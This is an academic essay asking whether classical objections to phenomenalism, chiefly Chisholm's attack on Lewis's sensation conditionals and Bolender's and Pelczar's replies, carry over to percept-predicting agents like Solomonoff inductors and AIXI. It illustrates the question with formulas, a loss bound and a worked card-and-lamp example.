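# Whether classical objections to phenomenalism apply to AI agents that predict percepts

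## What are phenomenalism and percept-predicting agents, and what do they share?

Phenomenalism is the view that physical reality is nothing more than actual and possible experience. On this view, for a table to exist is just for people to have certain experiences of sight and touch, or for it to be true that they would have them in the right circumstances. The table is not a hidden cause of those experiences. John Stuart Mill first stated the view in 1865, and several philosophers worked it out in detail in the first half of the twentieth century, but it is unpopular today. Its critics doubted that anyone could describe the relevant experiences without mentioning physical things. They also pointed out that what a person perceives depends on her position and condition as well as on the object, and they asked how a phenomenalist could believe in any mind but her own.

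Some idealized agents in the theory of artificial intelligence look rather like phenomenalists. A Solomonoff inductor, proposed by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in 1964, is an ideal predictor that receives a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter built on top of it, also acts and receives rewards. Each input to such an agent, such as a camera reading, is called a percept. A percept is only a symbol, and the term doesn't imply that the agent consciously feels anything. Still, everything these agents learn about the world comes from percepts, which raises the question of whether the old objections to phenomenalism apply to them too.

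### Permanent possibilities and doorknobs

Mill (1865), in *The Psychological Theory of the Belief in an External World*, explains what people mean by an external object using a piece of white paper on a table. When he goes into another room, he no longer sees the paper but still believes it is there. On his analysis, this means he believes that he would have the same sensations again if he went back, and that this was true at every moment in between. Mill calls these possible sensations "conditional certainties" to distinguish them from vague possibilities that experience gives no reason to count on.

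These possibilities have a structure. They come in groups, so that the look of the paper announces how it would feel. They also change in a regular order whether or not anyone is watching: the fire goes out while the household sleeps, and a possibility of warmth goes with it. Other people share them as well, although nobody else has Mill's actual sensations, and he thinks this is what finally makes the possibilities seem more real than the sensations. Hence his definition: "Matter, then, may be defined, a Permanent Possibility of Sensation." If every inhabitant of Calcutta died tomorrow, Calcutta would still exist, and all Mill finds in that belief is that he would have the usual sensations if something suddenly carried him to the banks of the river there. ("Permanent" is a little strong, since paper burns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception*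 (2001) prefers to speak of "actual and obtainable" sense-data, meaning the private items that a person immediately experiences.)

Much of Mill's chapter is a psychological account of how the association of ideas would produce a belief in external things in a mind that started without one, so it is not quite metaphysics in the modern sense. Ryan (1979), in *Mill on Hamilton's Philosophy*, warns that neither Mill nor his opponent William Hamilton drew the modern distinction between studying the mind empirically and asking what knowledge claims mean. The distinction matters because explaining how a belief arose does not settle what the belief means or whether it is true.

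The American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the view a more exact form in 1946. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* reports, someone considers the statement that there is a doorknob in front of her. Part of what it implies is that if she were to seem to see a doorknob, and were to seem to reach out and grasp it, then probably she would seem to feel something hard and round. Lewis's general form is

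$$(S \,\&\, A) \rightarrow (h)E$$

Here $S$ is a sensory cue, $A$ is the felt experience of doing something, $E$ is a further experience, and $(h)$ means "in all probability". The arrow marks a connection weaker than logical entailment, which people learn by induction and which supports claims about what would have happened. A sensation conditional is a statement of this form, which says that if certain experiences occurred, certain others would follow. These conditionals describe how things seem because Lewis wanted the "if" part to include no physical object and no physical fact about the observer. Roderick Chisholm's best-known objection is that Lewis could not keep such facts out. On Lewis's account, a statement about a physical object entails an indefinitely large set of these conditionals, and the set entails the statement.

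In PhilPapers' *Phenomenalism*, Michael Pelczar, a contemporary defender of the view, divides the classical position into two parts. The first is that any physical fact follows logically from some set of sensation conditionals. The second is that nothing else, such as God or an unknowable thing behind the appearances, needs to exist to make those conditionals true. Pelczar says the second part separates phenomenalism from traditional idealism. An idealist who says that God maintains the possibilities of sensing the paper while Mill is next door may agree with Mill about every conditional but disagree with him about what exists.

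### The Solomonoff inductor

Suppose that the percepts arrive as a string of bits. Fix a universal machine $U$, that is, a computer that can imitate any other, and let it read a program bit by bit while it prints output bit by bit. The inductor's prior probability for a string $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. To avoid double counting, the sum includes a program only if no shorter initial piece of it already makes $U$ print $x$. $M(x)$ is then the chance that $U$ prints something beginning with $x$ when a fair coin supplies the program. Each extra bit of program halves the weight.

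To predict, the inductor conditions on what it has seen. The probability that bit $b$ comes after $x$ is

$$M(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}$$

After a long run of 010101, the short program that prints "01" forever still contributes its full weight to the prediction that the next bit is 0. A program that prints the same run and then switches to all 1s contributes less, because it needs more bits to specify where to switch.

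The main reason to take this predictor seriously is a bound on its errors, and the proof is short. Charge the inductor $-\log_2$ of the probability that it gave to each bit that actually arrived. Certainty in the right bit costs nothing, a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and a probability of 1/1024 costs 10. Over the string $x_1 \dots x_n$ the charges add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log_2 \frac{M(x_1 \dots x_t)}{M(x_1 \dots x_{t-1})} \;\le\; -\log_2 M(x_1 \dots x_n)$$

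because every intermediate term cancels, and $M$ of the empty string is at most 1. Now let $p$ be any program that generates the data. Either $p$ or some initial piece of it appears in the sum for $x_1 \dots x_n$, so $M(x_1 \dots x_n)$ is at least $2^{-\ell(p)}$. Taking logarithms, the total loss is at most $\ell(p)$ bits.

That holds for every $n$, so if some 1,000-bit program generates everything a camera will ever record, the inductor loses at most 1,000 bits over the camera's whole life. It can therefore give the true next bit a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) proves more generally that a predictor that averages over a list of hypotheses, with weight $w(i)$ on hypothesis $i$, never does worse than hypothesis $i$ by more than $-\log w(i)$. The list can include probabilistic hypotheses, so the data need not be deterministic.

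Nobody can run the inductor, because it is uncomputable. For any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence that it fails to learn, by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. Any method that can learn every computable sequence, as the inductor can, must therefore be uncomputable. The choice of $U$ is also somewhat arbitrary, and a different universal machine gives the programs different lengths. And because some programs print a few bits and then stall, the probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1.

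Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs explains why the method works. The convergence and loss results require only that every hypothesis on the list gets some positive weight, which many weightings do. Lewis would probably have sympathised, since he held that simplicity settles "not truth or even probability but merely simplicity and convenience". The inductor differs considerably from the classical phenomenalist here, because the prior $M$ turns a difference in program length directly into a difference in probability.

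### AIXI

An inductor only watches. AIXI takes part, in cycles: at step $k$ it outputs an action $a_k$ and receives a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. Its hypotheses are programs that take the actions as input and return observations and rewards. The weight of a sequence of percepts, given a sequence of actions, is

$$\xi(e_1 \dots e_m \mid a_1 \dots a_m) = \sum_{q \,:\, q(a_1 \dots a_m) = e_1 \dots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

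AIXI then picks the action that begins the plan with the highest expected total reward up to some final step $m$:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_k + \dots + r_m)\, \xi(e_1 \dots e_m \mid a_1 \dots a_m)$$

The sums average over the percepts that might come back, and the later maxima assume that AIXI will go on choosing well.

Once actions are included, AIXI's predictions closely resemble Lewis's conditionals. Lewis's form is "given $S$, if $A$, then probably $E$", and AIXI predicts that, given the history so far, if the agent does $a$, it will receive $e$ with a certain probability. A single program $q$ determines a percept for every sequence of actions, including those the agent never carries out, so it amounts to a huge collection of Mill's conditional certainties. The match with Lewis is imperfect because his $A$ is an experience of acting rather than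 an output symbol, and his $S$ is a present sensory cue rather than the agent's entire past.

The loss bound carries over to AIXI's predictions, but only for the actions it actually takes. AIXI also assigns probabilities to the percepts that other actions would produce, and the bound, which is the reason given for using the method, doesn't cover these. Suppose AIXI never opens a certain door, and two programs agree about everything except what it would see behind that door. No percept will ever favor one program over the other, so if both fit the history, the ratio of their weights stays where their lengths put it at the start. Mill likewise can't test what he would see of the white paper while he stays out of the room, although he has at least been in there before.

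### Four claims that go by one name

"Phenomenalist" can stand for at least four claims, and a good deal depends on keeping them apart.

The translation thesis holds that every statement about physical things means the same as some statement about experience. Lewis accepted it, and Mill seems to have accepted it too, since he said that his definition of matter "includes the whole meaning attached to it by the common world".

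A different claim, about what exists, is that physical things are nothing over and above actual and possible experience. Mill makes this claim too, when he says that he does not believe in matter in any other sense. Pelczar (2019), in *Defending Phenomenalism*, takes physical things to be a certain kind of possibility for experience, and presents this as a rival to materialism and dualism. A view of this kind does not require the translation thesis. Factual phenomenalism says only that the facts about experience fix the physical facts, even if nobody can translate a single sentence. Conversely, Lewis kept the translation but denied that a table is just the sum of its appearances, and he insisted that the truth of a belief about the table does not depend on any mind.

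Another claim, about evidence, is that beliefs about the physical world ultimately rest on experience alone. Many realists agree, including those who follow Locke in inferring external objects as the best explanation of their sensations. Getting from this claim to phenomenalism requires another premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Hume: people can know a causal connection only by experiencing both the cause and the effect. It follows that nobody can infer a cause that lies outside experience. If people nevertheless know about tables, that knowledge must be about experience.

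The last claim, about value, is that how good an outcome is depends only on the experiences in it. Neither Mill's definition of matter nor Lewis's conditionals implies this. Mill says that life would go on exactly as it does now if nobody believed in matter in any sense other than his, but this is a remark about how people would act and leaves open what is worth wanting.

The formulas contain the claim about evidence, with one qualification. Only percepts and the agent's record of its own actions change a hypothesis's weight, but the starting weights come from the choice of machine, not from experience. The claim about value does not apply to the Solomonoff inductor, which has no goals. AIXI's goal is to maximise a sum of rewards, each of which is part of a percept, but someone could build AIXI without thinking that reward is good.

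The claim about meaning is absent, because $M$ and $\xi$ range over programs and strings, and neither contains a sentence about tables that could need translation.

The formulas don't specify what exists, and this is where the comparison with phenomenalism is easiest to overstate. One program might compute the physics of a whole room, including a table, and then apply a bridge rule, which picks out the states of the room that are the agent's percepts. Another might produce the same percepts for every sequence of actions without computing anything that corresponds to a table. These programs are predictively equivalent, and the formulas distinguish them only by length. Whoever runs the inductor may treat its highest-weighted program as a description of a real room or as a useful device for predicting the next bit.

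If anything, the form of the hypotheses leans away from phenomenalism. According to the second part of Pelczar's view, the conditionals need nothing behind them, but a program is a mechanism that produces them. The inductor raises or lowers its confidence in such mechanisms without ever observing one, which is the kind of inference that Hume's premise rules out and Locke's followers rely on. This does not make the inductor a realist, since the program it ends up favoring might not contain a room at all. But describing an agent as defined by its percepts is a much weaker claim than calling it a phenomenalist about the world.

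Two arguments start from this mixed result. Both are reconstructions that combine premises from the philosophy of perception with premises from the theory of agents like AIXI. The no-translation argument is that objections to the translation thesis do not apply to such an agent, because its hypotheses are programs and it never has to restate a claim about physical things as a claim about percepts. The recurrence argument is that perceptual relativity (the dependence of what is perceived on the object, the conditions and the perceiver together) and other minds still pose problems for the agent, about where its percepts belong in a modelled world and what it is able to value.

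## Which objections to phenomenalism concern translation, and which do not?

Many philosophers thought Roderick Chisholm's 1948 paper *The Problem of Empiricism* had refuted phenomenalism. In *Factual Phenomenalism*, Bolender (1998) agrees that Chisholm refuted the translation thesis, but thinks these philosophers were wrong to conclude that he had also refuted the broader claim that physical facts depend on facts about experience. If Bolender is right, Chisholm's objection doesn't apply to an agent that translates nothing, though other objections may.

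### Doorknobs and blue light

Chisholm's argument relies on the fact that adding a premise never makes a valid deduction invalid. If a statement $P$ entails a statement $T$, then $P$ together with any further statement $M$ also entails $T$. So to show that $P$ doesn't entail $T$, Chisholm only has to find an $M$ that could be true along with $P$ while $T$ is false.

Let $P$ be "There is a doorknob in front of me", said by a particular woman. Let $T$ be Lewis's conditional that if she seemed to see a doorknob and to grasp it, she would probably seem to feel something hard and round. Let $M$ be the statement that she can't move her arms but hallucinates moving them. $P$ and $M$ can both be true. In that case she can seem to see the doorknob and to grasp it, but she probably won't seem to feel anything hard or round, because her hand is lying in her lap. $T$ is then false, so $P$ doesn't entail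 $T$.

In Bolender's second example, a red book is under a strong blue light. The book is still red, but redness probably wouldn't appear to someone looking at it. So "The only book in front of me is red" doesn't entail that if the speaker seemed to see a book, redness would very probably appear to her.

The blue light is outside the perceiver and makes the conditional about the book false for everyone who looks at it. The paralysis makes the conditional about the doorknob false only for the woman who has it, since a visitor could still reach out and feel the knob. A phenomenalist might try to answer the doorknob example by appealing to what most people would feel, but a similar appeal wouldn't help with the book.

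The natural repair is to add conditions that rule out such cases. Instead of translating "There is a doorknob in front of me", the phenomenalist translates "There is a doorknob in front of me, and I am neither paralysed nor hallucinating", and she adds to the statement about the book that it is under white light. But these conditions are about bodies and lamps, so she has to translate them too. She might say that the presence of white light entails that someone who seemed to see a sheet of paper would probably seem to see white. That fails if the person is wearing tinted glasses, so she has to add that the person isn't, and then translate the statement about glasses. Every repair brings in another physical term, so she never finishes the translation. She could put the conditions into the "if" part of the conditional instead, but then the conditional is no longer about experience alone. PhilPapers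 lists this manoeuvre among the standard complaints, as a way of cheating.

Lewis had a more careful version of that idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that the relevant conditions must themselves be appearances, so the cue $S$ would include the look of daylight or the feeling of being clear-headed. This makes counterexamples only slightly harder to build, because a drug might produce both the hallucinated grasp and a feeling of perfect clarity.

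Bolender takes the regress to show that no purely sensory statement is a necessary condition for any physical statement. This claim goes a little further than the two examples support, since nobody has checked every possible conditional. Every statement also entails trivial conditionals, such as "if it seemed red, it would seem red", but those are useless in a translation. Still, the method for constructing counterexamples looks general, and it seems fair to ask Lewis for a conditional that this method can't refute.

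A translation has to work in both directions, but Chisholm attacked only the inference from the claim that there is a doorknob to claims about experience. He left open whether all the facts about experience together guarantee that there is a doorknob.

### Lewis's reply

Lewis answered in the same issue of the *Journal of Philosophy*, in *Professor Chisholm and empiricism* (1948). He wrote that his kind of empiricism would be "altogether indefensible" if no statement of objective fact had consequences for experience without further premises about the conditions of perception.

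He argued, to begin with, that the rule about extra premises doesn't apply when the conclusion is about probability. Something like this is certainly true of conditional probabilities. The probability that an animal can fly, given that it is a bird, is high. Given that it is a bird and a penguin, the probability is about zero, and the two figures don't conflict. In the same way,

$$\text{Prob}(E \mid P, S, A) > 0.5 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Prob}(E \mid P, S, A, M) < 0.5$$

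can both hold. There is a doorknob, a feeling of hardness is likely given the doorknob and the grasp, and it is unlikely once the paralysis comes in.

This fails as an answer to Chisholm because neither inequality is $T$. Lewis's conditional relates $E$ to $S$ and $A$, and doesn't include $P$. Lewis claims that $P$ entails the conditional, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, $P$ can't be true while the conditional is false, whatever the conditional is about.

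Lewis could instead say that the inequalities themselves give the meaning of $P$. But if they are truths of logic, every statement entails them, so they can't distinguish a claim about a doorknob from a claim about a teapot. Lewis would also have as much reason to include the inequality that mentions $M$ as the other one, so the meaning of "doorknob" would include remarks about paralysis. If people learn the inequalities from experience instead, they must already be able to recognise doorknobs and paralysed arms, and Lewis wanted to explain how people come to recognise such things.

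His other reply is more promising. He considers how the disturbance would show up in experience, which the encyclopedia illustrates with a woman whose fingers a doctor has permanently numbed. Normally she would notice, because her fingers would tingle. If she seemed to see a doorknob, had tingling fingers and seemed to grasp the knob, she would probably not feel anything hard. That is compatible with the conditional that if she seemed to see a doorknob and seemed to grasp it, she would probably feel something hard. Suppose instead that she had the anaesthetic an hour ago and it has no noticeable effects. She remembers plenty of doorknobs that felt hard and round, so on her evidence this one probably will too. The conditional is only about what is probable, so it can be true even if she then feels nothing hard. Or suppose that her fingers have been numb for as long as she can remember. Then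 her memories don't support the conditional, but she never expected doorknobs to feel hard. The encyclopedia takes from Roderick Firth the suggestion that the conditional is therefore not part of what she means by "doorknob".

This reply seems to block the counterexample, provided that "probably" means "probably, on the evidence she has". But Lewis wanted the conditional to describe what would happen if she reached out, and in the case of the hidden anaesthetic she would feel nothing. If the conditional is still true, it is a truth about her evidence, and it is hard to see how a doorknob could consist in truths about her evidence. Lewis might not have minded, since he denied that objects are just collections of appearances. A phenomenalist who makes a claim about what exists can't use the reply so easily.

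### Borrowed words and whole theories

Chisholm let Lewis describe the experiences however he liked, but Wilfrid Sellars, according to PhilPapers, objected that people have to use physical vocabulary to say which experiences they mean. He also objected that the phenomenalist relies on physical space and time. The earlier examples do both, since the woman seems to see a *doorknob* and Mill would see his paper again if he went back *into the room*. Bolender admits that words such as "grasping" and "contacting" would eventually have to be removed.

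Lewis thought that people could use ordinary words for objects in a special, expressive way. Someone who says "I seem to see a doorknob" in this way conveys only how things look, and implies nothing about what she would experience next. Sellars held that anything capable of being true gets its meaning from its role in a shared practice of inference and correction, which leaves little room for a statement that nobody could correct. But Lewis also thought that people need expressive language only to discuss knowledge, not to have it. If that's right, Sellars's objection is about what philosophers can put into words. It would damage the translation thesis without showing that doorknobs are anything more than possibilities of experience.

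Quine drew a more general conclusion from Chisholm's examples, that individual statements about objects have "no fund of experiential implications to call their own". If a woman seems to grasp a doorknob but feels nothing, she may conclude that there is no doorknob, that her arm is paralysed, or that her fingers are numb. Her experience counts against the whole set of beliefs that led her to expect something hard, but it doesn't show which one is false. Lewis replied that the beliefs aren't tested only as a group, because each starts with its own probability. If she has good reason to trust her arms, she should mainly doubt that there is a doorknob. That is sensible advice about evidence, but it doesn't show that the statement about the doorknob implies any experiences by itself.

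Quine's point is a serious problem for anyone who wants to translate one sentence at a time. But someone could accept it and still hold that the physical facts as a whole depend on the facts about experience as a whole. PhilPapers credits David Armstrong and J. J. C. Smart with another difficulty, that nobody has a plausible analysis of "electron" in terms of experience. This is also compatible with dependence, since an electron might depend on possible experiences in some way that nobody can spell out.

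### Why are the conditionals true?

Even if Lewis had won the whole argument about meaning, it would still be natural to ask why his conditionals are true. The phenomenalist answers that nothing makes them true.

Armstrong and Smart objected that conditionals about what someone would perceive can't be basic facts. Pelczar gives an example that illustrates the objection, though he uses it for the other side: a wine glass would shatter if someone dropped it because of how its silicon atoms are arranged now. Philosophers call this arrangement a categorical basis, meaning a fact about how a thing is as opposed to what it would do. Similarly, Mill would see the white paper if he went back into the room, and most people would say that this is because there is paper in the room reflecting light. A phenomenalist can say this too, but for her the presence of the paper just is the truth of many conditionals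 like the one she is trying to explain.

Pelczar replies that the right model is radioactivity, not fragility. A radioactive atom has the potential to decay, and as far as anyone knows, nothing grounds that potential; it is a basic fact about atoms of that kind. The example shows that an ungrounded potential isn't absurd, but it's less clear that the example covers the phenomenalist's case. The atom's potential belongs to the atom, whereas the possibility of seeing the paper is supposed to be more basic than the paper and doesn't obviously belong to anything.

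Smart and Mackie raised a different worry, about the order of experience. Mill himself emphasised that the look of the paper indicates how it will feel. Suppose that on each of twenty visits to the room, a look of paper and a feel of paper either both occur or are both absent. If each had an even chance of occurring and nothing connected them, the probability of this agreement would be $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. With paper in the room, the agreement is expected.

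The phenomenalist doesn't have to accept the calculation, because she thinks a basic law connects the look and the feel. Her opponents have basic laws too. Pelczar also allows her to explain some potentials for experience by other potentials, so she can say that the possibility of warmth disappeared because the fire went out. But her opponents can explain the look, the feel, the sound of tearing and everyone else's view of the paper by a single sheet, while she has to accept as basic that these fit together. This leaves a lot unexplained, which doesn't refute her but is probably a better reason to doubt phenomenalism than anything Chisholm said.

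Michael Williams has repeatedly rejected the idea that the external world is the best explanation of certain features of experience, as Brandon (2002) discusses in *Michael Williams and the Hypothetical World*. His main argument concerns how to describe those features. Sellars's complaint about borrowed words seems to apply here too. If nobody can describe the order of experience without mentioning paper and rooms, then nobody can offer paper and rooms as a hypothesis to explain an order they had already noticed.

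Bolender thinks phenomenalists get something in return for the missing explanation. They infer only further experiences, and people check such inferences every day, as when they wait to see whether the sun comes up. Their opponents infer something behind experience, which nobody can check directly. Mark Sainsbury objects that the two inferences are equally safe, because any future experience that conflicted with one would also conflict with the other. Bolender replies that the opponents also risk believing in a realm that doesn't exist. They do run that risk, but phenomenalists still haven't explained how experiences came to be so orderly.

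Mackie also objected that if nothing makes the conditionals true, they amount only to a very convincing appearance of a physical world. Pelczar's discussion of a world made of disembodied minds suggests a reply. Ancient Greeks, Newtonians and modern physicists have disagreed completely about what trees are made of, but they have all believed in trees. A phenomenalist can claim to be offering another account of what trees are made of. Whether this reply is persuasive depends on whether saying that trees are "nothing but possible experiences" seems to explain what they are made of or to deny that they exist.

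### Dependence without translation

Bolender gives up translating physical statements into statements about experience, but he still holds that the physical truths depend on the truths about experience. A possible world's sensory Book is the set of all truths about experience in that world, including truths about what people would experience in circumstances that never arise. Its physical Book is the set of all its physical truths. In his first version, factual phenomenalism is the claim that any two worlds with the same sensory Book have the same physical Book, a kind of dependence philosophers call supervenience.

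He borrows an analogy from Armstrong to show that the claim doesn't require translation. A nation is nothing more than people standing in certain relations. Yet someone can understand that the United States entered the Second World War without knowing which members of Congress decided what, or having a list of all the other decisions that would have amounted to the same thing.

The conditional about what the paralysed woman would feel if she seemed to grasp the doorknob is false whether the doorknob is real or she is only hallucinating it. But the sensory Books for the two situations still differ elsewhere, because if the doorknob is real, a visitor who seemed to reach for it would probably feel it. Chisholm can make any single conditional fail by changing the circumstances, but the change makes a difference to other conditionals. The factual phenomenalist needs there to be some such difference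 in every case but doesn't have to say what it is, which also makes her claim hard to test.

Bolender argues that only the complete sensory Book can guarantee any physical fact. A. J. Ayer had argued that less would do: if his telephone suddenly turned into a flowerpot, he would still say that there had been a telephone. Bolender imagines a stranger case, in which a voice out of nowhere correctly predicts that he will have bizarre experiences, such as seeming to see hamsters at control panels inside people's heads. If the voice then announced that no physical object had ever existed, he thinks he ought at least to hesitate about the telephone. But this shows only that later evidence could make someone doubt that there was a telephone. It doesn't follow that the earlier experiences failed to settle whether there was one.

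The example also fits badly with Bolender's later refinement. As first stated, factual phenomenalism allows a world where one impression of colour is slightly darker than in ours and the only physical object is something like a toothbrush bristle. To exclude this, Bolender requires that worlds be as similar physically as they are in their sensory facts. A few strange days with a voice are a small part of a world's sensory Book, so on the refined version they should make only a small physical difference, and the telephone should still exist.

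To show that phenomenalism can survive the loss of translation, Bolender compares it with materialism about the mind. Materialists once hoped to find a physical condition both necessary and sufficient for each mental state, such as the firing of C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre) for pain. Then Hilary Putnam suggested that creatures physically very different from us, perhaps even computers, might feel pain, in which case no particular physical condition is necessary for it. Many remained materialists but claimed only that the physical facts as a whole fix the mental facts. Bolender calls the obstacles facing the two views "formally identical" and asks why phenomenalists didn't respond in the same way.

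The comparison holds in one important respect, since both critics showed that a necessary condition was missing, and in neither case does it follow that the dependence fails. It gives less reason for optimism about phenomenalism, because the necessary conditions are missing for different reasons. Putnam's computer lacks C-fibres because something else does their job. Chisholm's conditional fails because another physical fact, the paralysis, interferes, so the phenomenalist needs physical facts to say when her conditionals hold. Behaviourism, which identifies mental states with dispositions to behave, is a closer comparison. A man in pain may not wince if he wants to hide it, so the behaviourist needs other mental states to say when his conditionals hold. Pelczar accepts that phenomenalism resembles behaviourism in dealing with dispositions, though few philosophers would welcome that resemblance.

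The materialist's base consists of actual brains and nerves, whereas much of the phenomenalist's consists of conditionals about what people would experience if things were otherwise. Moving from translation to supervenience does not explain why those conditionals are true. Bolender also asks for a stronger kind of dependence than materialists usually do. They usually allow exceptions in remote possible worlds, such as ones with angels, but he wants factual phenomenalism to hold in every conceivable world, so that people can know it without relying on experience.

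Pelczar's version gives up logical entailment as well as translation. He considers a world in which a computer feeds brains in vats all the experiences that people have in the actual world. That world contains every experience and every potential for experience that ours does, but it has no trees, only a barren planet with the computer and the brains. He grants all of this, and so grants that the facts about experience don't logically entail that there are trees. He claims instead that a world with all *and only* our world's experiential features would also have all our world's physical features. The vat world has extra experiential features, because it includes a potential for experiences of vats.

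A law of nature might prevent anyone from perceiving the vats. Pelczar answers that experiences of vats would occur if not for that law, and that nothing similar is true in our world. This saves the claim rather too easily, because if an experience that the laws of nature forbid can count as a difference between two worlds, it is hard to describe any physical difference without a difference in potentials. The phenomenalist also seems to work out which potentials exist by first asking where the vats are, although on her view the potentials should come first.

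Pelczar's treatment of rival scientific theories commits him to more. Suppose that two theories agree about every possible observation, but one posits zeta particles and the other omega waves. If they describe two different worlds, the facts about experience don't fix the physical facts. Pelczar thinks his best reply is that the theories describe one world in two ways. He cites matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, which physicists stopped treating as rivals once von Neumann had proved them empirically equivalent. This example favours his reply because von Neumann found the same mathematical structure in both. It is much less obvious that two theories must describe the same world when they share only their predictions, and programs that make the same predictions can also have nothing else in common.

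## Do these objections apply when hypotheses are programs?

Chisholm objects to the claim that a statement about a doorknob has certain consequences for experience. A Solomonoff inductor doesn't make such claims. It drops the programs whose output doesn't match its percepts and weights the rest by length. According to the no-translation argument, Chisholm's objection and others like it therefore don't apply to such an agent.

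The objection applies only to a claim that a statement about experience follows from a statement about a physical thing. The formulas for $M$ and $\xi$ contain no such pair of statements. Checking a program's output against the percepts so far doesn't require deciding what the program means, or whether it means the same as some list of percepts.

Quine argued that experience counts against whole bodies of belief. This was a difficulty for Lewis, but it is how the inductor works. Each program predicts the entire stream of percepts, and one wrong bit eliminates the whole program. The agent never has to find the faulty line, because the sum already includes another program that differs only in that line and has its own weight.

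Chisholm's regress of physical terms does not arise either. Lewis had to avoid mentioning lamps and paralysed arms in his conditionals, but a program can have one internal state for the lamp and another for whether the camera works. Such states are allowed because the hypotheses were never required to refer only to percepts.

This argument seems right, but it shows only that an agent can make predictions without translating statements about objects into statements about percepts. A printed tide table predicts the height of the water without translating any statement about the moon, and nobody considers that a defense of phenomenalism. The argument doesn't settle how much such an agent can find out about objects like cards and doorknobs.

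### A card, a lamp and a switch

Suppose an agent's camera points at a card under a lamp. The card and the lamp are each red or white, and the camera reads red if either is red. The agent can flip a switch, which changes the lamp to the other color if the switch works. To keep the sums short, suppose only four programs have any weight.

| Program | Card | Lamp at the start | Switch | Length | First reading | Reading after one flip |
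|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | white | red | works | 20 bits | red | white |
| 2 | red | white | works | 20 bits | red | red |
| 3 | red | white | dead | 19 bits | red | red |
| 4 | white | red | dead | 19 bits | red | red |

The first reading is red, which fits all four. A 19-bit program weighs twice as much as a 20-bit program, so the weights are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2 : 2, and

$$P(\text{white card}) = \frac{1+2}{1+1+2+2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

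Now the agent flips the switch. If the reading turns white, only program 1 survives, and the agent is certain that the card is white. If the reading stays red, program 1 drops out, and

$$P(\text{white card}) = \frac{2}{1+2+2} = \frac{2}{5}$$

Lewis would have looked for a conditional that follows from "The card is white". The obvious candidate is "If the camera reads red and the agent flips the switch, the camera will read white". If the switch is dead, this conditional is false even though the card is white, just as paralysis made the doorknob conditional false. But the agent doesn't need "The card is white" to entail the conditional. It gives weight both to program 1, where the conditional holds, and to program 4, where it fails, and it can still learn the card's colour from a white reading.

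The red reading is less encouraging. Programs 2, 3 and 4 give red for every sequence of flips, which makes them predictively equivalent. No later percept can change the ratio of their weights, so the probability of a white card stays at 2/5 forever. The probability that the switch works is likewise stuck at 1/5. Flipping it a thousand more times won't help, because in program 2 the lamp changes colour each time and the red card hides the change. (Whether the agent could have any reason to care depends on its goals.)

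The figure of 2/5 also depends heavily on the choice of universal machine. On another machine, program 4 might take only 16 bits while the others keep their lengths. Its weight would then rise from 2 to 16, and the probability of a white card after the flip would be 16/19, or about 0.84. The loss bound limits how much a bad choice of machine can worsen predictions of percepts, because programs that predict wrongly lose their weight. But nothing limits the machine's effect on the probability of a white card, because a program can be wrong about the card without ever making a wrong prediction.

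Another program prints "red" forever and computes no card, lamp or switch. If it is 15 bits long, its weight on the same scale is 32. After the flip it has 32/37 of the total weight, about 86 percent, and the programs that compute a card share the rest. This is sensible, because a camera that has only ever produced one symbol gives little reason to believe in a card. When the percepts are richer, a program that computes a whole room may well be the shortest way to produce them, but no theorem guarantees this.

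A person who wants to know what the agent believes still has to do something like translation. Programs have no labels on their internal states, so to report that the agent gives "The card is white" a probability of 2/5, someone has to go through the programs and decide which states count as a white card. This translation connects talk about cards with program states, not percepts, so Chisholm's argument doesn't apply to it. But it is harder than the table suggests. Programs 3 and 4 each contain one red thing, one white thing, a camera that responds if either is red, and a switch that does nothing. If they contain nothing else, they are the same program with the table's labels "card" and "lamp" swapped.

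Pelczar said that rival theories with the same predictions describe one world in two ways. He would be right about programs 3 and 4, stripped down like this. They would differ about the card only if they computed something more, such as that the card is flat and the lamp is hot, even though none of this ever reaches the camera. Either way, his reply doesn't cover program 2, because flipping the switch changes something in program 2 but not in programs 3 and 4, so swapping names can't turn program 2 into either of them.

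### What does a red reading tell the agent?

The agent is certain that the reading was red, but the reading alone doesn't make it certain of anything about the card. The reading doesn't even prove that either the card or the lamp is red, since a program that models a faulty camera could produce the same symbol.

Schwarz's account of perception in *Imaginary Foundations* (2018) fits agents that predict percepts rather well. He argues that an agent that responds optimally to its senses may need an extra, "imaginary" dimension of possibility in addition to the ways the world might be. Perceptual experience makes the agent certain of propositions in that dimension. Schwarz thinks this preserves part of the empiricist idea that all knowledge rests on sense-data, while avoiding most of its problems.

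The card example shows why such propositions are useful. A red reading is strong evidence that the card is red if the agent knows the lamp is white, but no evidence if it knows the lamp is red, so no fixed message about the card would be right in both cases. An agent can handle both cases by recording only "red reading" and using its beliefs about the lamp to judge what the reading implies about the card.

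Schwarz (2019), in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, suggests that because human brains process sensory information in this way, experiences seem to have properties that the physical facts don't determine. He calls this appearance an illusion, but he thinks people are not mistaken when they judge that someone feels pain. In his summary of the paper, he explains that beliefs in imaginary propositions exist to make updating efficient and sensitive to context. An agent that gave all these propositions zero credence would have a broken update system, even though nothing in the world makes any of them true.

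If Schwarz is right, phenomenalism gets the order of explanation nearly backwards. Mill and Lewis started from sensation and tried to account for objects like paper and doorknobs. On Schwarz's view, sensory propositions are a device for revising our beliefs about them. If there are no facts about sensation, it would be odd to say that a doorknob consists in such facts.

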